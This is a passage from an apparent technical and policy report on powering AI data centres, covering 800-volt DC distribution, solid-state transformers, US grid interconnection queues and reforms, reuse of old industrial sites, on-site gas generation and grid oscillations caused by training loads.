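The higher voltage also saves copper, because it needs less current. A megawatt takes 2,500 amps at 400 volts DC but 1,250 at 800 (MoveTheNeedle.news, *SolarEdge develops 800 VDC power for AI data centres*, 2026), so a conductor needs about half the copper at 800 volts. The saving is much larger inside the rack. Supplying a 1 MW rack at 50 volts would take 20,000 amps, and the copper bars would leave too little room for the computers.

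The saving in the building's wiring is smaller. Three-phase AC at 480 volts needs about 1,200 amps in each of three conductors to deliver a megawatt, or 3,600 in total. DC at 800 volts needs 1,250 amps in each of two conductors, or 2,500 in total, which takes about 30% less copper. The 800-volt layout is an improvement for 100-kilowatt racks, and something like it is nearly necessary for megawatt racks.

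### How a solid-state transformer works

Some 800-volt designs keep ordinary transformers and add a large rectifier, which turns AC into DC. Others replace both with a solid-state transformer, which uses transistors for most of the power conversion.

The main idea is to shrink the transformer by raising the frequency of the current. A transformer's core has to carry the magnetism that builds up during each half-cycle, so shorter cycles allow a smaller core. Raising the frequency from the grid's 60 cycles a second to 20,000 would in theory cut the core's cross-section by a factor of 333. The real reduction is smaller, because high-frequency cores carry less magnetism for their size and the insulation for 13.8 kV takes up space.

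The incoming line feeds modules connected in series, which share the voltage. Each phase of a 13.8 kV line peaks at about 11.3 kV, so with 12 modules per phase, each module handles a little under 1 kV. Transistors in each module convert its share to DC and then to AC at thousands of cycles a second. A small transformer lowers that voltage and electrically isolates the servers from the grid. A rectifier then converts the transformer's output to 800 volts DC, and the modules' outputs combine in parallel to supply the full current.

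Because the modules are identical, a factory can make and test them in large numbers. Enphase, a maker of solar inverters, plans to build its solid-state transformers from 5-kilowatt modules, according to Volts' *The transformative potential of solid-state transformers*. Delivering 100 MW would take 20,000 of them, before spares. An electronics plant can copy a production line for such modules more easily than a transformer maker can train workers to wind coils. In a takeoff, being able to expand production quickly could matter more than the savings in copper and energy.

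### Equipment for 100 MW

Suppose a site delivers 100 MW to its racks and uses another 25 MW for cooling and everything else. Each pad-mounted transformer carries 2.5 MVA (megavolt-amperes), and each rectifier or solid-state transformer carries 2.5 MW. The site keeps one spare for every three units in use. The AC backup system loses 4%, so the pad-mounted transformers that feed it must supply 104 MW. That takes 42 transformers, plus 14 spares.

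| Equipment | AC layout | 800 V DC with ordinary transformers | 800 V DC with solid-state transformers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substation transformers, 75 MVA | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| High-voltage breakers and medium-voltage switchgear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pad-mounts for the computers | 56 | 56 | None |
| Low-voltage AC switchgear for the computers | 56 sets | Up to 56 sets | None |
| AC backup systems | 133 MW | None | None |
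| Batteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large rectifiers | None | 54 | None |
| Solid-state transformers | None | None | 54 |
| Pad-mounts for cooling | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| DC breakers, with 1 MW racks on two feeds each | None | About 250 | About 250 |

Based on Yao and Dvorkin's figures for metal per GVA, the 56 pad-mounts and the AC backup systems contain about 49 tonnes of copper and 121 tonnes of steel. The solid-state design needs neither the pad-mounts nor the AC backup systems, though its own modules use some metal. All three layouts need the three substation transformers, which contain about 15 tonnes of copper and 232 tonnes of steel.

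The new designs therefore remove equipment that takes about a year to arrive, but they still need the large transformers that can take two or three. They won't help a site open sooner if it is waiting for its substation. An off-grid site could gain more, because many gas engines and small turbines generate at or near 13.8 kV, which solid-state transformers can take directly. Such a site might not need a large transformer, though it would still need medium-voltage switchgear.

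Solid-state equipment saves a small but useful amount of energy. It loses about 2% of the power, compared with about 4% for conventional transformers and rectifiers, according to T&D World's *NC State, NYPA and EPRI Demonstrate Megawatt-Class Solid-State Transformer*. Delivering 100 MW therefore takes about 102 MW instead of 104.

### Pilots and first sales

The efficiency figure comes with the best independent test so far. North Carolina State University built a 1 MW prototype, and EPRI supervised its test on a live distribution line. The project's leader, Srdjan Lukic, called it the first independently verified solid-state transformer of its size on a utility line. The 100 MW site would need 54 machines, each two and a half times as large as the prototype, and they would have to run for years.

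The Chinese energy company Envision claims to be further along, and in November 2026 it announced the first commercial use of an integrated 800-volt system, at an AI campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Tom's Hardware's *China deploys 'world's first' 800-volt DC power system* describes a solid-state transformer that converts 10 kV AC directly to 800 volts DC, with batteries to absorb sudden changes in the chips' power demand. Envision plans to expand the campus to 3 GW. It hasn't published independent measurements of efficiency or cost, and the announcement doesn't show how the system performs under sustained full load, as TechRadar's *Has China cracked the AI data center power problem?* points out.

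SolarEdge, another maker of solar inverters, has one conversion stage running under load in its laboratory. It claims over 99% efficiency for the transformer cell, but that is only one part of the system, so the figure isn't comparable with the university's 98%. Enphase has demonstrated conversion from 13.8 kV AC to 800 V DC and aims for volume deliveries in 2028.

Price has held the technology back for years. Volts puts a solid-state transformer at five to ten times the price of a conventional one, but an AI company might well pay that. If a pad-mount costs $200,000, the 56 in the example cost about $11 million. At five to ten times the price, 54 solid-state transformers would cost $54–108 million, or $43–97 million more. That is before subtracting the cost of the backup systems and switchgear that the site no longer needs. Each month that 100 MW of computers sits idle costs $83 million,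 so the new equipment would pay for itself if it brought the site into operation two to five weeks earlier.

Few buyers will be able to get solid-state transformers in quantity until 2028. Anyone equipping a site for 2027 has to order pad-mounts and switchgear now or use an 800-volt design that keeps ordinary transformers. By then, the Charlotte, Jonesville and South Boston plants should also be running, if they open on schedule. They could shorten the wait for conventional equipment and weaken the case for paying more for solid-state transformers.

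### What could run short next

Solid-state transformers need many power transistors, often made of silicon carbide or gallium nitride. Electric cars and solar inverters use the same kinds of chips. If power passes through three sets of switches in each transformer, the 100 MW site needs about 400 MW of switching capacity, including spares. That is as much as the motor drives of 2,700 electric cars at 150 kW each. Building 10 GW of such data centers a year would take the switching capacity of 270,000 electric cars, a little over 1% of the roughly 20 million sold annually.

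The true share would be higher, because a car needs full power for seconds at a time, while a data center runs around the clock and needs more chip area for the same power. Even at several times this estimate, the total volume of chips looks manageable. A shortage is more likely in particular devices. Designs with fewer modules need higher-voltage transistors, which manufacturers make in smaller quantities. Electronic Design's *900-V Bidirectional GaN Powers Solid-State Transformers Key to AI* (2026) reports that Enphase's design depends on a new 900-volt gallium-nitride switch that Infineon, a German chipmaker, will supply. Until a second company makes an equivalent part, problems at Infineon could stop production.

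Direct current is harder to interrupt than alternating current. When a breaker opens, current keeps flowing through an arc of hot gas between its contacts. Alternating current at 60 cycles a second drops to zero 120 times a second, which helps put the arc out. Direct current doesn't drop to zero by itself, so a DC breaker has to stretch and cool the arc or cut the current with transistors. It also has to act fast, because batteries and capacitors on an 800-volt line can feed a very large current into a short circuit almost at once.

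Solar farms, railways and ships already use DC breakers, but a data center needs hundreds of them, and they must isolate one faulty rack without cutting power to its neighbors. If manufacturers rely on transistors for this, breakers will compete with solid-state transformers for the same chips. Electricians will also need training to work safely with the breakers.

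## Getting a grid connection, or taking over one that exists

A data center with its transformers and switchgear in place still can't draw grid power until the utility approves the connection and finishes any upgrades the grid needs. New power plants also need approval to connect. Both waiting lists, called queues, hold far more projects than anyone will build, and in 2026 regulators began rewriting the rules for joining them.

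### Connecting a power plant

Regional grid operators manage most of the American grid. PJM, the largest, covers an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina, and ERCOT covers most of Texas. The steps are roughly the same everywhere, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026):

1. The developer applies, pays a deposit and, in most regions, proves that it controls the land.
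2. In the system impact study, engineers add the plant to a computer model of the grid at peak demand, look for equipment that would overload, and estimate what upgrades would cost.
3. The developer decides whether to continue at that price. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point.
4. Engineers work out how to join the plant physically to the grid and give the developer a second quote.
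5. Both sides sign an interconnection agreement, and the utility starts building the upgrades.

Grid operators used to study projects one at a time, which made each result depend on the projects ahead of it. Suppose a power line can carry 1,000 MW and carries 880 MW at peak. Two developers each propose a 400 MW plant nearby. Electricity spreads over every available route, so only part of each plant's output, say 100 MW, would flow over this line. The first plant raises the flow to 980 MW, which is within the limit, but the second raises it to 1,080 MW, so its developer has to pay the full cost of upgrading the line, say $60 million. If the first developer withdraws, the second plant no longer needs the upgrade, and engineers have to redo its study.

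Most operators now use cluster studies, which model many projects together. In a cluster study, each developer would pay $30 million, because each contributes equally to the overload. A withdrawal can still force a new study, but one project matters less in a group of hundreds. Restudies can be expensive for developers. Works in Progress describes a 242 MW wind farm whose upgrade bill rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was running.

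The median plant that started operating in 2005 had waited less than 20 months. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the median wait in 2025 was well over three years from request to agreement and more than five years from request to operation, according to the American Public Power Association. These medians cover different groups of projects, but they suggest that up to two years pass between agreement and operation. Developers in one survey said transmission construction was the leading cause of delay.

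A signed agreement doesn't guarantee that a project will connect soon. About 46 GW of projects in PJM had agreements, but PJM connected only about 2.1 GW of new capacity in 2025, nearly all of it solar, according to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM awards interconnection agreements to 23 BESS resources*. PJM now expects most new applicants to get an agreement within one to two years. That would help, but faster studies can't speed up projects that already have agreements and are waiting for equipment, permits or money.

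### Why the queues are so long

Developers usually have to apply for a connection to find out what it costs. Applying has been cheap, so power-plant developers file duplicate and speculative requests, as data-center developers do, and keep the one with the lowest quote. The extra applications make everyone wait longer, which gives developers more reason to apply early and file several requests.

Of the capacity that entered American grid connection queues between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. Even among those that sign a connection agreement, more than 40% withdraw. Queue totals are therefore a poor guide to future supply.

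The first row below is Berkeley Lab's count. The second comes from *Queues Are Healing* (2026) by Interconnection.fyi, a data company that works with the lab. The PJM figure comes from PJM's *Over 700 new generation projects accepted into first cycle* (2026), and the Texas data-center figure comes from Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026).

| Queue | Date | Size |
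| --- | --- | --- |
| US power plants and storage | End of 2025 | 2,061 GW |
| US power plants and storage | End of June 2026 | 1,919 GW |
| ERCOT, power plants and storage | End of 2025 | 408 GW |
| PJM, first cycle under new rules | August 2026 | 201.5 GW in 715 projects |
| ERCOT, large consumers | August 2026 | 474 GW in over 1,800 projects |

The national queue for power plants peaked at nearly 2,600 GW in 2023. Part of the decline since then is due to better rules. But Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* (2026) links the wave of withdrawals in late 2025 to changes in tax law, and to deadlines at which developers in two large regions had to commit money or withdraw. Solar, storage and wind capacity in the queue shrank, while gas grew by 86% to 253 GW. If gas projects finished at the historical rate of 13%, about 33 GW would be built. The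 share completed could be higher, because developers now have buyers waiting, or lower, because they also need turbines.

Several grid operators have opened fast tracks for the plants they consider most useful, and many are trying automation and AI to shorten connection studies. Works in Progress argues that operators should auction places in the fast track, because a developer's bid would reflect problems that an official scoring projects could not know about, such as neighbors who will object or an endangered bird's nest on the site. AI companies can outbid almost anyone, so auctions would probably shorten the wait for data-center power more than the wait for other projects.

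### Connecting a data center

A large consumer applies to the local utility, and each utility has its own procedure. Engineers check whether the new load would overload lines or pull the voltage too low, and whether the system would stay stable if a fault disconnected the load. The utility then designs a substation and any new lines, signs a contract with the customer, builds them, and usually supplies the power in stages.

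In PJM, the utility plans the local upgrades and PJM checks only that they don't harm the wider grid, according to *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states. Texas used a similar process until 2026. Utilities studied each request alone and repeated the work when nearby projects changed, and ERCOT then reviewed each request in isolation, according to Mondaq's *ERCOT’s Proposed “Batch Zero” Process* (2026).

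Transmission costs rarely hold up a grid connection. Buckeye, an electric cooperative in Ohio, told FERC that about 10 GW of demand growth in one part of PJM, mostly from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment. That is about $1.2 billion per gigawatt, compared with roughly $30 billion per gigawatt for the computing hardware. But other customers object to paying part of the transmission cost through their electricity bills, and disputes over who pays can delay approval.

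AI data centers also cause technical problems that older factories did not. Their demand can rise or fall quickly when a training run starts or stops. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which manages the grid in the central states, now limits large consumers to changes of 20 MW per minute unless it directs otherwise. At that rate, a 1 GW site would need 50 minutes to go from zero to full power. SPP also requires equipment that lets the transmission operator disconnect the site remotely.

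### FERC's June orders

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators, including PJM, to justify their rules for large consumers or propose better ones. It found that PJM had no specific procedure for studying large consumers' connection requests. FERC suggested that the rules cover any new site that draws 50 MW or more and connects above 69 kilovolts, and that operators finish studies within 60 to 90 days of a request. It also asked for clearer rules on who pays for upgrades, services for customers willing to cut their demand, and joint studies of data centers and nearby power plants. A data center beside a new plant may need far fewer grid upgrades than either would alone, since much of the power never leaves the area.

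The orders didn't change existing contracts, and they left retail service and the siting of data centers to the states. PJM had proposed to cut off large consumers first if they didn't bring matching new generation. In October, FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

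The operators replied on November 16. According to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, PJM proposed to study power plants and large consumers together in a single one-year review. That is well below the years that plants now wait, but several times longer than FERC's target for a large consumer. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes the other proposals:

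- PJM would let data centers connect sooner if they can cut their demand within five minutes of an instruction. A site that failed once would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it.
- SPP would spread the cost of a new connection's upgrades across the region only up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. The $25 million limit applies to anything above 50 MW, so a 1 GW site would pay for nearly all of its own upgrades.
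- New England's operator would require customers who want guaranteed service to bring new power supply.

None of these proposals was in force by the start of December 2026, and PJM asked for some of its changes to take effect in March 2027. Once in force, the proposals would mainly shorten the studies and let some sites start before the upgrades are finished. Utilities would still take as long to build a line.

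### The pause in Texas

ERCOT lies outside most of FERC's authority. On the same day as FERC's orders, Texas regulators approved Batch Zero, a new process in which ERCOT studies all qualifying consumers of 75 MW or more together. They are sorted into three groups, according to Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026). The most advanced projects count as base load and keep their place without further study. ERCOT studies a second group and divides the available grid capacity among its members. The rest wait for a later batch, which should open for applications in summer 2027, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026).

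Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most projects had to post $50,000 per megawatt to enter. That is $50 million for a 1 GW site, which would keep out a speculator without backers. But the hardware for such a site loses $10 billion in value a year, or $50 million in less than two days, so an AI company could easily afford to apply at several sites and abandon some of them.

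On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the connection process. ERCOT stopped sorting the Batch Zero projects and stopped authorizing new data centers and cryptocurrency mines to switch on. The auditors planned to check developers' qualifying claims, such as that they controlled a site, and remove projects whose claims were materially false, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. They were also collecting information about water use, tax breaks and ownership from data centers of 25 MW or more. The pause didn't cover sites under construction that already had approval, sites that generate all their own power, or parts of Texas outside ERCOT, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026).

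In September, Abbott also stopped the state's environmental permits for data centers. Permitting resumed in mid-November, which led to reports that the freeze was over, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by November 28 that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT's reports were due on December 10, and regulators planned to discuss them a week later.

In September, ERCOT provisionally placed 66.4 GW of projects in the base-load group and 127.9 GW in the group to be studied, and excluded 302.2 GW. The base-load projects equal 73% of the state's record demand of 91 GW, set in July, but regulators don't expect all of them to be built. Before the audit interrupted the work, ERCOT planned to allocate capacity in April 2027 and finish its transmission plan that fall. If transmission takes as long to build as it has in the past, a project that needs a new line from that plan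 is unlikely to have full power before the 2030s.

### The Duke estimate of 76 GW

A grid has to meet demand in the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, so much of its capacity is idle the rest of the time. For half of 2024, at least 42% of ERCOT's capacity was unused. Data centers that cut their use in those few hours could run on the idle capacity without new power plants.

Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in February 2025 how much new load the grid could take if that load cut its use when demand was too high. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid regions covering about 95% of American peak demand. For each region, they treated the highest summer and winter demand on record as the most the system could handle. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted the energy it would have to give up whenever the total exceeded that limit.

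Suppose a region's record demand is 100 GW and a developer adds 5 GW of load. To keep the total from exceeding the record, the new load has to cut back only when other demand exceeds 95 GW. If that happens for 55 hours a year, and the total would otherwise be 2 GW above the record on average during those hours, the new load uses 110 GWh less. That is 0.25% of the 43,800 GWh it would use in a year at full power.

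| Yearly energy given up | New load the grid could take | Average hours a year with some cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |

Giving up 0.25% of a year's energy is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours. The cuts are spread over 85 hours, so they average about a quarter of the load, and each lasts less than two hours on average. Using the same cost figures as for delay, losing 0.25% of a year's use of 1 GW of AI hardware costs $25 million, about as much as one day's delay.

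The estimate is still an upper limit, for reasons the Duke team partly acknowledged. It leaves out transmission inside each region, so a region with 10 GW of room may have none where the developer wants to build. It also assumes that the plants that met past record demand are available in every other hour. Owners schedule maintenance in spring and fall because demand is low then, and a constant new load would leave less time for it. Plants also fail, and during a storm in December 2022 nearly a quarter of PJM's generating capacity was out of service. Data centers following a rule based only on demand wouldn't have known how much to cut. Closing old plants lowers the limit too.

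The room for flexible load also runs out quickly. Doubling the cuts from 0.25% to 0.5% adds only 22 GW, because each addition pushes more hours over the limit. Even with 0.5% cuts, PJM has room for an estimated 18 GW, while it expects data centers to add 30 GW by 2030. ERCOT has room for an estimated 10 GW, a small part of its base-load group. Flexible load can postpone the need for new plants in these regions by a few years at most, and electric cars or new factories would use some of the same room.

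### Contracts and trials since the estimate

In the best-documented test, in Phoenix in May 2025, the startup Emerald AI worked with Oracle, Nvidia and the local utility to cut the power use of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours. It did this by slowing or pausing less urgent jobs, while the most urgent ones kept running at the promised speed. The test showed that the software works, but the whole cluster drew only a few hundred kilowatts, so it gave little evidence about whether a gigawatt site running a single training job could do the same. In August 2025, Google signed agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce the power used by its AI work when the grid is strained.

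A site with batteries doesn't have to slow its chips when its power is cut. To cover an average cut, a 1 GW site would need about 250 MW for 1.7 hours, or 425 MWh. At $200–300 per kilowatt-hour, the batteries would cost around $85–130 million, less than half a percent of the hardware cost. The worst hours would need more, and diesel backup generators could cover some of them where air permits allow.

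Grid operators have moved faster than data centers. SPP already sells large consumers interruptible power for up to seven years while they wait for firm supply, under a service approved in June. Under ERCOT's Batch Zero, each studied project gets a guaranteed amount of power and a higher maximum. To use more than the guaranteed amount, a project must either cut back when ERCOT tells it to or install generation on site. A 2025 Texas law also requires new sites of 75 MW or more to be able to cut demand in grid emergencies.

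Some of the offers don't suit AI. SPP has proposed a service that would cut a customer's power to zero whenever the local price exceeded $25 per megawatt-hour. Wholesale power in the region often costs about that much, so the site could be shut down for a large part of the year. A bitcoin mine might accept that, but AI chips cost far more than the electricity they use, so a company would lose too much by leaving them idle.

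### Bitcoin mines

A developer can avoid much of the queue by buying a site that already has a connection. Bitcoin mines are the obvious candidates because they also house large numbers of computers. In early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration identified 137 American mines, and the 101 for which it had data could draw a combined 10.3 GW or so. Individual sites range from a few megawatts to several hundred.

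The substation is the main part of a mining site worth keeping. Mining computers run in simple sheds cooled by fans. They often have no backup power, because a mine that stops for an hour loses only that hour's income. An AI site needs liquid cooling, batteries, generators, fast fiber connections and floors that can hold racks weighing more than a tonne.

The cost of converting a bitcoin mine depends on how much of the old building can be reused. Riot Platforms, a mining company, agreed in January 2026 to convert a finished building in Rockdale, Texas, for the chipmaker AMD. It estimated the cost at about $90 million for 25 MW of IT power, or $3.6 million per megawatt. Galaxy, another mining company, is rebuilding its Helios mine in West Texas for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers. The first 133 MW costs about $1.75 billion, or $13 million per megawatt, which is as much as a new data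 center. The conversion does save Galaxy time. It leased the first phase in 2025 and planned to deliver it in the first half of 2026.

Converting a bitcoin mine can still run late. Core Scientific, once one of the largest American miners, signed its first contract with CoreWeave in June 2024 and later expanded the plan to about 590 MW of IT power. Its campus in Denton, Texas, fell several months behind in late 2025 because of bad weather and design changes. A year and a half is a reasonable estimate for a large conversion. That is about as long as ordinary construction takes, but a conversion avoids the wait for a grid connection.

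Converting Bitcoin mines to AI data centers also takes flexible load off the grid. Texas miners shut down when power prices spike, and Riot earned about $32 million in credits for doing so in August 2023. If an AI company takes over the same connection and keeps running through the peak, the grid needs more power at that time than it did before. Grid operators are likely to notice. PJM's proposed rules would record each large consumer's existing demand and study any increase above it, so a buyer would avoid a study only by staying within the mine's old limit.

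### Aluminum smelters

A smelter makes aluminum by passing a huge current through molten salts, which takes around 14.5 MWh per tonne of metal. If the power fails for more than a few hours, the metal freezes in the cells and can ruin them. Smelters therefore have strong, duplicated grid connections built for constant use, which suit AI data centers better than a mine's connection does.

Little else is reusable. The rectifiers supply an enormous current at about a thousand volts, which no data center could use, and the buildings have to be demolished or gutted. Old smelters also leave contaminated soil and waste that the buyer may have to clean up. If the large transformers in the high-voltage yard are in good condition, reusing them can avoid a wait of years for new ones.

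Alcoa's smelter at Rockdale closed in 2008. A bitcoin mine moved in about a decade later, and Riot bought it in 2021 and expanded it to 750 MW. The AMD building is on the same site, which has gone from aluminum to bitcoin to AI in less than 20 years. A smelter near Frederick, Maryland, closed in 2005, and a developer bought the land in 2021 for a data-center campus. Century Aluminum shut its smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, in 2022 and sold the site in early 2026 to TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that is moving into AI. TeraWulf says 480 MW of power is available there.

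Few sites like Hawesville are left. In 2024, American smelters had the capacity to make about 1.36 million tonnes of aluminum a year, which would take 2.2 GW, and roughly half of that capacity was idle. Smelters that closed earlier once used perhaps another 5 GW, but utilities have since sold much of that power to other customers. AI companies can pay several times more for electricity than smelters can, so they could also buy out the smelters still running. But that would free only about 1.1 GW, and the US government has raised tariffs to keep American smelters open.

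### Retired coal and gas plants

The United States had about 318 GW of coal plants in 2011 and has roughly 175 GW now. Each closed plant leaves a switchyard and lines that could carry its full output. Closed nuclear plants do too, and owners are restarting a few of them.

A power plant's connection gives it the right to send power out, but a data center needs to take power in. Although the same lines can usually carry it, the region has just lost the plant's output, so the utility has to study whether enough power can reach the site from elsewhere. The connection is more useful for a new power plant, which can replace the old one with few upgrades. In PJM, an owner loses the right to deliver capacity one year after a plant closes unless they have applied to reuse it.

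The conversions so far differ widely in speed:

- Widows Creek, Alabama. Google announced a data center in 2015, the year the coal plant closed, and broke ground in 2018.
- Somerset, New York. The 675 MW coal plant closed in March 2020. TeraWulf started mining bitcoin there in 2022 and signed its first AI lease in December 2024.
- Homer City, Pennsylvania. The coal plant, of about 1.9 GW, closed in July 2023. Its owners plan up to 4.4 GW of gas generation, mostly for data centers on the site, with first power in 2027.

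At Homer City, the power plant and site preparation will cost more than $10 billion, or about $2.3 million per megawatt, excluding the data centers. Almost everything except the grid connection, the water supply and the land has to be new. The site's owners had secured seven large turbines from GE Vernova, with deliveries starting in 2026. A developer who bought a similar plant today would have the connection but would have to wait for turbines behind earlier buyers.

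### How much this stock could supply

The estimates below are rough and cover the United States to 2030. The mine figure assumes that half to two thirds of the capacity is large enough and close enough to fiber. The smelter figure counts the idle plants and a few older sites. The coal and gas figure assumes that a fifth to a quarter of the capacity McKinsey expects to be retired becomes data-center supply.

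| Type of site | Total stock | Plausible by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bitcoin mines | At least 10 GW | 5–7 GW |
| Aluminum smelters | 2.2 GW, plus older sites | 1–3 GW |
| Coal and gas plants retiring by 2030 | 50–75 GW | 10–19 GW |

The total is 16 to 29 GW, about a fifth to a third of the 86 GW that Wood Mackenzie expects American data centers to add between 2026 and 2030. Mines and smelters, the sites that can draw power soonest, account for 6 to 10 GW of the total, or one to two years of data center growth at the 2025 rate. Companies have already leased or bought many of the best of these sites.

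The figure for retired plants is the least certain. Since 2025 the federal government has ordered several old plants to stay open past their closing dates, and utilities have postponed other closures because demand is rising. Those plants keep supplying power, but they don't free their connections for anyone else. Where a plant does close, most of the capacity that could use its connection would come from new gas turbines, so it can't be added to the total that turbine makers can deliver.

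## Small gas turbines, engines and fuel cells at the site

A developer who can't get a grid connection, new or second-hand, can put a power plant next to the data center. Large gas turbines would burn the least fuel, but someone ordering one now will probably wait until the 2030s, so many developers buy smaller machines. Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 GW of firm orders for on-site power at AI data centers, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026 alone. They expect only about 3 GW of American computing hardware to run on such plants by the end of the year. (They write for SemiAnalysis.)

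### Four kinds of machine

Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive generators. Truck-mounted turbines are small units that arrive on trailers, nearly ready to run. Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders to push pistons, which turn a generator. In solid-oxide fuel cells, oxygen passes through a hot ceramic layer as charged atoms and reacts with the fuel on the other side, which drives a current without a flame.

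| | Unit size | Efficiency | Delivery | Cost per kW | NOx, tons a year per GW | Factory output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aeroderivative turbines | 30–115 MW | 36–43% | 12–18 months | $1,600–2,000 | About 1,000 with catalysts | No figure |
| Truck-mounted turbines | About 15–35 MW | 35–38% | Months, if a unit is free | Often rented | About 3,400 at xAI's site | No figure |
| Reciprocating engines | 0.5–20 MW | 42–49% | 1–2 years | $1,700–2,000 | About 1,000 with catalysts | INNIO: 3.5 GW in 2025, about 10 GW by 2030 |
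| Solid-oxide fuel cells | Under 1 MW | 50–60% | Months for small sites | $3,000–4,000 | About 15 | Bloom Energy: 2 GW planned for the end of 2026 |

The efficiencies and costs are rough, typical values. Makers seldom publish prices, and the shortage has probably pushed 2026 quotes higher. The aeroderivative delivery time dates from October 2025, when S&P Global (2025) reported that waits were lengthening. NOx means nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The 1,000-ton figure uses Holbrook and colleagues' example of 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour, and the truck figure comes from estimates by opponents who are suing xAI. The fuel-cell figure comes from a permit application in New Mexico.

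Low efficiency matters less to an AI data center than to a utility. A turbine with 38% efficiency burns about 50% more gas per unit of electricity than a large combined-cycle plant with 58% efficiency. With gas at $4 per million British thermal units, the extra fuel costs a 1 GW site about $110 million a year, roughly what the site loses if its computers sit idle for five days.

Data-center buyers have gone well beyond the usual suppliers. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found that a seller of cruise-ship engines had a data-center contract and that a developer had placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power product. SemiAnalysis counted 12 manufacturers with data-center orders of several hundred megawatts in 2025 and 22 a year later.

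### Why small units arrive sooner, and how many spares they need

Engines need no single-crystal blades, and utilities buy fewer of them than large turbines. Factories build engines in large numbers and ship them almost complete. A site can also start in stages. Two dozen 4.25 MW engines can power a first 100 MW building while crews install the rest, whereas a 400 MW turbine produces no power until the whole machine is ready.

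Small units also need less spare capacity. For a combined-cycle plant, S&P Global (2026) gives typical outage rates of 2% for breakdowns and 7% for planned maintenance. Suppose every machine is out 9% of the time, independently of the others. With N machines on site, the chance that exactly k are out is

C(N, k) × 0.09^k × 0.91^(N−k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k machines from N. Holbrook and colleagues put the average availability of the American grid at 99.93%. To match it, an off-grid site drawing a steady 1 GW needs enough machines that the chance of having too few running stays below 0.07%.

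| Machine | Needed to supply 1 GW | Needed on site | Total capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.25 MW engine | 236 | 277 | 1,177 MW |
| 30 MW aeroderivative turbine | 34 | 45 | 1,350 MW |
| 400 MW heavy-duty turbine | 3 | 7 | 2,800 MW |

The engine site has 41 spares, and 25 of them cover the machines that are out on an average day, so accepting 99% availability would save only five engines. Staggering the planned maintenance would save more. But engines need frequent service, including a partial overhaul after about 20,000 hours. The calculation also does not include failures that hit every machine at once, such as a break in the gas pipeline.

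### Why training makes power demand swing

Training a large model keeps tens of thousands of chips in step. In each round, every chip processes its own share of the data, then all of them pause to exchange results. A chip draws close to its full power while it computes and much less while it waits. *EasyRider* (2026) reports a drop of 80% within milliseconds for Nvidia's H100. Because the chips pause together, the drops add up across the site. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia used readings from a real training job to show that most of the swinging happens at 0.2 to 3 cycles a second. They warned that the swings could reach hundreds of megawatts.

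A turbine and its generator are heavy rotors on one steel shaft, which twists slightly, like a spring. When the data center draws more power, the generator becomes harder to turn and the shaft twists further. Every shaft has natural frequencies at which it vibrates after a disturbance. If demand rises and falls at one of these frequencies, each swing in demand adds to the vibration, and the repeated twisting can eventually crack the metal.

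Shafts naturally vibrate at about 7 to over 100 cycles a second, well above the frequency of the main training swings. But an abrupt swing also contains faster, weaker ones. If demand jumps between 0 and 100 MW once a second, the component at 19 cycles a second still has an amplitude of about 3.4 MW. *DC-TORQ* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a grid with ten generators, using shaft data from three real ones, and limited the extra torque on each shaft to a tenth of its rated value. Away from the natural frequencies, it took swings of hundreds or thousands of megawatts to reach that limit. At the worst frequency, about 22 cycles a second, it took only 1.17 MW, and the figure near 19 was similar, so the 3.4 MW in the example would exceed it. The dangerous frequency ranges are narrow, however, and in one test the vibration took 20 seconds to build up, so a job whose rhythm drifts would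 do less harm. Real swings are also less abrupt than the example, which makes their fast components weaker.

Utilities have seen such oscillations. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), Dominion Energy traced a sustained oscillation of 14.7 cycles a second in Northern Virginia to a single data-center campus in 2025. ERCOT has proposed limiting fast swings to 10 MW from peak to trough. That is an amplitude of 5 MW, still four times what Tang and colleagues' model grid tolerated at its worst frequency. The problem is greater off the grid, because a few dozen machines absorb a swing that hundreds of power plants would otherwise share.

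### How batteries smooth the swings

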